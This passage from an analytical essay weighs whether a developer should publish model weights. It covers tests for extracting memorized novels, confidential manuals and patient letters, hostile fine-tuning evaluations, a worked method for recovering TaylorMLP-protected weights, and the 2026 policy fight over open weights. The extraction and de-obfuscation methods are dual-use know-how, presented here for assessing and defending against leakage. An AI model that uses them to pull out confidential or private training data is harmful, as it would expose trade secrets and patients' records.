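The developer can find out which novels the weights contain by running the search that recovered *Harry Potter* on each one, starting from the first few words. Perhaps a dozen will come out nearly whole. These novels aren't secret, but a European court might follow the Munich ruling and treat the weights as copies, and the developer couldn't comply with an order to withdraw weights it had already released. It should license those books or train without them. Licensing may well be cheaper, because copies and quotations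 turn up all through the training data and removing them would mean training the model again. The developer might reasonably accept the smaller risk from novels that only a matched comparison can detect.

The developer owns the questions and answers, so the decision is commercial. The developer can extract substitutes for them from its own model, as Barbero and colleagues did, and train a small model on the substitutes. If that model does nearly as well as one trained on the originals, a release will give competitors most of the originals' value. A developer that releases the model anyway can at least withhold the weights from before fine-tuning, since one of the known methods needs both versions.

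The patient letters need the least testing. Even if only three of the 2,000 letters can be recovered from the model, it isn't anonymous. The hospital also supplied the letters for a different purpose, so releasing the model could breach the hospital's terms whatever the tests find. The developer should go back to the weights from before fine-tuning and repeat the fine-tuning without the letters, which takes little compute compared with the main training.

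### The manuals

The developer splits the manuals into 5,000 passages of 100 tokens and calculates how likely the model is to produce the second half of each passage when given the first half. To test at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the developer also needs at least 999 comparable passages that the model never saw. The best source would be manuals the firm wrote after the developer collected its data. The developer already has 1,000 pages of the firm's secrets, and the firm may not want to give it more, so an outside laboratory could run the test for both.

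With 999 controls, a passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than all of them. Suppose 40 of 5,000 passages do. About 5 would pass by luck even if the model had memorized nothing, so perhaps 35 of the 40 were memorized. The 5 is only an average, and the actual number can vary widely because all the passages are compared with the same controls. If the highest control score happens to be low, many passages will beat it by luck. If the passages are otherwise independent, there is about a 6 percent chance of 15 or more lucky passes, but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of 40 or more. Using 9,999 controls, with the cutoff set so that 1 in 1,000 passages still pass by luck on average, would roughly halve the variation in that number.

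Next, somebody has to read the 40 passages. Suppose 28 are safety warnings that the firm also prints on its public data sheets. The other 12 come from pages the firm wants to protect. One of them, a list of valve settings, has a 1 percent chance of appearing on each try, so it has a 95 percent chance of appearing within 299 tries. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes less than a second. Each of the other 11 has about a one-in-a-trillion chance per try, and some may be false positives. At the same speed, it would take 95 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing any particular one of them.

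These figures apply to someone who already has the first half of the passage. To find out what a competitor could get, the developer should write prompts from public information, such as the names of the firm's equipment and likely chapter titles. Running ten thousand prompts 299 times each would take about 50 minutes. The developer should also ask the model for the valve settings in plain words and compare its answers with those of a model that wasn't trained on the manuals.

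If neither method works, people in the coatings trade probably couldn't readily get the settings, and a release might leave the firm's secret intact. The developer still shouldn't publish this version. A former contractor with half a page could complete the list at once, and after the firm's letter the developer can't say it didn't know the manuals were confidential.

### The biology papers

The developer can start with multiple-choice questions about biology, but should also fine-tune a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, connect it to a search engine, and compare it with existing open models given the same fine-tuning and search access. Few developers do anything like this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

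If the altered copy adds little to what people can already download, the biology papers are no reason to withhold the weights. If it adds a lot, the developer should keep the model on its own servers, since the filter evidently didn't remove enough.

### How long the results stay valid

All these tests measure what people can extract with current methods. The 95-year estimate assumes random sampling. For some passages, the search that Cooper and colleagues used probably needs less than a 5,000th of the computation, which would cut the time to about a week. One in a trillion is also less remote than it sounds, because over 50 tokens it means that the model gives each correct token a probability of about 58 percent on average, and any token above 50 percent is already the model's first choice.

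A company can retest a hosted model every year and withdraw it if a new extraction method succeeds. A developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so it has to consider how long each secret must be kept. A price list that expires in spring needs only a few months of protection, and the developer could delay the release until then. But the firm may run its plants from the same manuals for twenty years, and a patient's diagnosis can stay sensitive for life.

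Nobody can forecast extraction methods twenty years ahead. If text must stay secret that long, failed attacks today are weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe. The developer needs protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, such as leaving the text out of the training data or training with differential privacy.

If developers applied that standard to every page they collected, they could hardly release anything, because any web-sized collection probably contains somebody's confidential documents. The standard makes more sense for documents the developer knows about and for kinds of data that can do serious harm, such as medical records. For everything else, a developer can reasonably rely on the evidence that models rarely retain a page that appears only once in the training data, and accept that they sometimes will.

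### What the developer can change first

Removing duplicates before training is the easiest precaution. It would reduce how much of the novels the model memorizes, but it would have little effect on memorization of manuals that appeared only once.

Filters could have caught the hospital's letters and the pages marked "confidential". But Casper and colleagues point out that a filter's mistakes may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when fixing them may mean training again from scratch. Removing the manuals could cost less if the developer regularly saved copies of the weights. If the whole run cost $10 million and the manuals appeared only in the last tenth, the developer could retrain without them from a copy saved just before that, for about $1 million.

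Differential privacy would probably reduce a general model's ability too much if the developer used it throughout training. It is more practical for a small fine-tuning set. If the hospital let the developer train on its letters, the privacy guarantee should cover each patient, not just each letter, because a patient may have several letters.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in open-weight safety, in five areas: choosing training data, making safeguards resist tampering, testing models after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies. They discuss a proposal to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures. If a developer did the same with the valve settings, somebody could follow the false settings in a real plant. Such edits also don't generalize reliably, so the model might still give the true settings when someone words the question differently.

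Researchers can sometimes tell from weights alone whether one model was derived from another. After a release, the coatings firm might use this to trace modified copies of its model that could still contain its manuals. It would still have to persuade the people who have those copies to stop using them.

Staged release lets the developer host the model first and watch what people try to extract. Casper and colleagues note that a developer planning to publish the weights would typically let these early users fine-tune the model on whatever they like, because restrictions would hide the misuse it wants to see. Since the firm's letter identified the manuals, the developer can also block any output that matches their text.

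For this model, the developer should first repeat the fine-tuning without the letters and offer the resulting model as a hosted service with that filter. Meanwhile, it can license the novels that the model reproduces in full and retrain from a checkpoint saved before training on the manuals. It can then run all the tests again and, if the model passes, publish the fine-tuned weights.

### Weights that people can run but not read

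A developer in a hurry might try to publish the weights in a protected form. In 2024, researchers proposed a method called TaylorMLP, which replaces many of a model's weights with other numbers computed from them. Users can run the model on their own computers, up to about eight times more slowly, but supposedly can't recover the original weights or fine-tune them.

In the layers that TaylorMLP protects, the model multiplies a weight *w* by *f*(*z* + *b*), where *z* comes from the user's input, *b* is another weight, and *f* is a function that everyone knows. TaylorMLP hides *w* and *b*. It publishes a point *z*<sub>0</sub> and a series of coefficients that approximate the result near that point, including

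θ<sub>1</sub> = *w* *f*′(*z*<sub>0</sub> + *b*) and θ<sub>2</sub> = *w* *f*″(*z*<sub>0</sub> + *b*) / 2.

Neither coefficient reveals *w* while *b* is unknown. But dividing one by the other cancels *w*:

2θ<sub>2</sub> / θ<sub>1</sub> = *f*″(*z*<sub>0</sub> + *b*) / *f*′(*z*<sub>0</sub> + *b*).

Only *b* is unknown in this equation, so a computer can solve for it and then calculate *w* from θ<sub>1</sub>. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, did this to six models with up to 13 billion parameters. They recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the protected weights to within 1 percent of their true values. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost 22 cents. They add that a developer that had already published a model under this scheme couldn't easily switch to another.

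Other schemes may hold up better. But even a perfect version of TaylorMLP would not have protected the manuals, because the disguised model gives practically the same outputs as the original. Anyone could still get the valve settings by prompting it, though more slowly. Yang and colleagues propose formal definitions of security for future schemes, but these don't rule out this kind of leak either. One of the strictest requires that an attacker be unable to tell which of two models, both trained on the same data, the developer released. A scheme could meet that requirement even if the released model reproduced its training data word for word.

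Casper and colleagues discuss three alternatives that leave the developer some control. The developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, tie the model to particular secure hardware, or publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing layers if they are a small part of the model. Existing encryption methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, and this model has roughly a thousand times as many. If the first or third method worked, it would protect the manuals mainly because users would still need the developer's server, where the developer could count their requests and cut them off.

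### The 2026 argument over restrictions

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered a listing that would have effectively barred American companies from using several Chinese developers' models without a licence. After Kimi K3 appeared, the Treasury Secretary said the government could impose sanctions.

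Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, and Microsoft led an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), published on 24 July. Meta was among the 25 companies that signed it that day, and OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people studying a model will find more of its flaws, as happened with open-source software.

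Many of the signatories would benefit from this policy. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if they all bought access from five providers, but adds that this doesn't make the argument wrong. Tom's Hardware notes that all the model developers among the first signatories already published weights.

Anthropic, which has not published the weights of its Claude models, didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants the government to keep powerful chips from China, act against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access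 helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks that in biology an attacker might work quickly while a vaccine takes years.

Anthropic's critics doubt its motives too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration, is among those who warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) says the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government shut off the company's most powerful model. People who want stricter rules have also criticized Anthropic. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim,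 2026) argued that a leaked draft law from the company might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

Masnick's charge is partly fair, because mandatory testing could work like a ban. If testers judge a model by what it does after hostile fine-tuning, a powerful open model may be unable to pass, while a hosted version of the same model passes easily. If they test only the version the developer supplies, they miss the main risk of publishing the weights. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are riskier, but the result will depend heavily on which method the law requires.

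*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not put the Chinese developers on the list by October. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other bills that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before any advanced model is released.

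Jensen Huang, the letter's best-known supporter, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but the company says its strategy hasn't changed. IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Nvidia still plans to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models, for $12.9 billion. If the purchase goes through, the coatings firm might have to send its takedown request to a company that sells the chips people use to run those models.

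### What the disclosure test contributes

The two sides agree that nobody can recall published weights, and they argue mostly about what models can do. Confidential data in the weights is a separate problem. A safety test for biological weapons wouldn't detect the valve settings or a patient's letter, so a model could pass every test Amodei wants and still disclose them. Lawmakers could require developers to report extraction tests alongside safety tests.

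Disclosure also weakens the letter's comparison with open-source software. When somebody finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can publish a fix and users can install it. Someone who finds the manuals in a released model can tell the developer, but existing copies will still contain them, and competitors would learn where to look from a public warning. But openness does help the firm find out whether the model contains the manuals, because it can test downloaded weights privately.

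A ban on using Chinese models would do little to protect anyone whose secrets are in them, because competitors elsewhere could still download the weights and search them. A company might also lose secrets through a model it didn't help make. SiliconANGLE reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If the accusation is true, some of what Anthropic kept on its own servers may now be in weights that Moonshot published.

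But a model can be dangerous without disclosing anybody's documents. One that learned to find new software flaws through practice may contain knowledge that appears in no training text, and the four levels of recoverability can't measure that. They also don't measure the benefits of a release. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, mentions the analysis of sensitive data as one legitimate use of open models. The hospital might prefer an open model for summarizing its letters, because it could run the model on its own computers instead of sending the letters to a developer.
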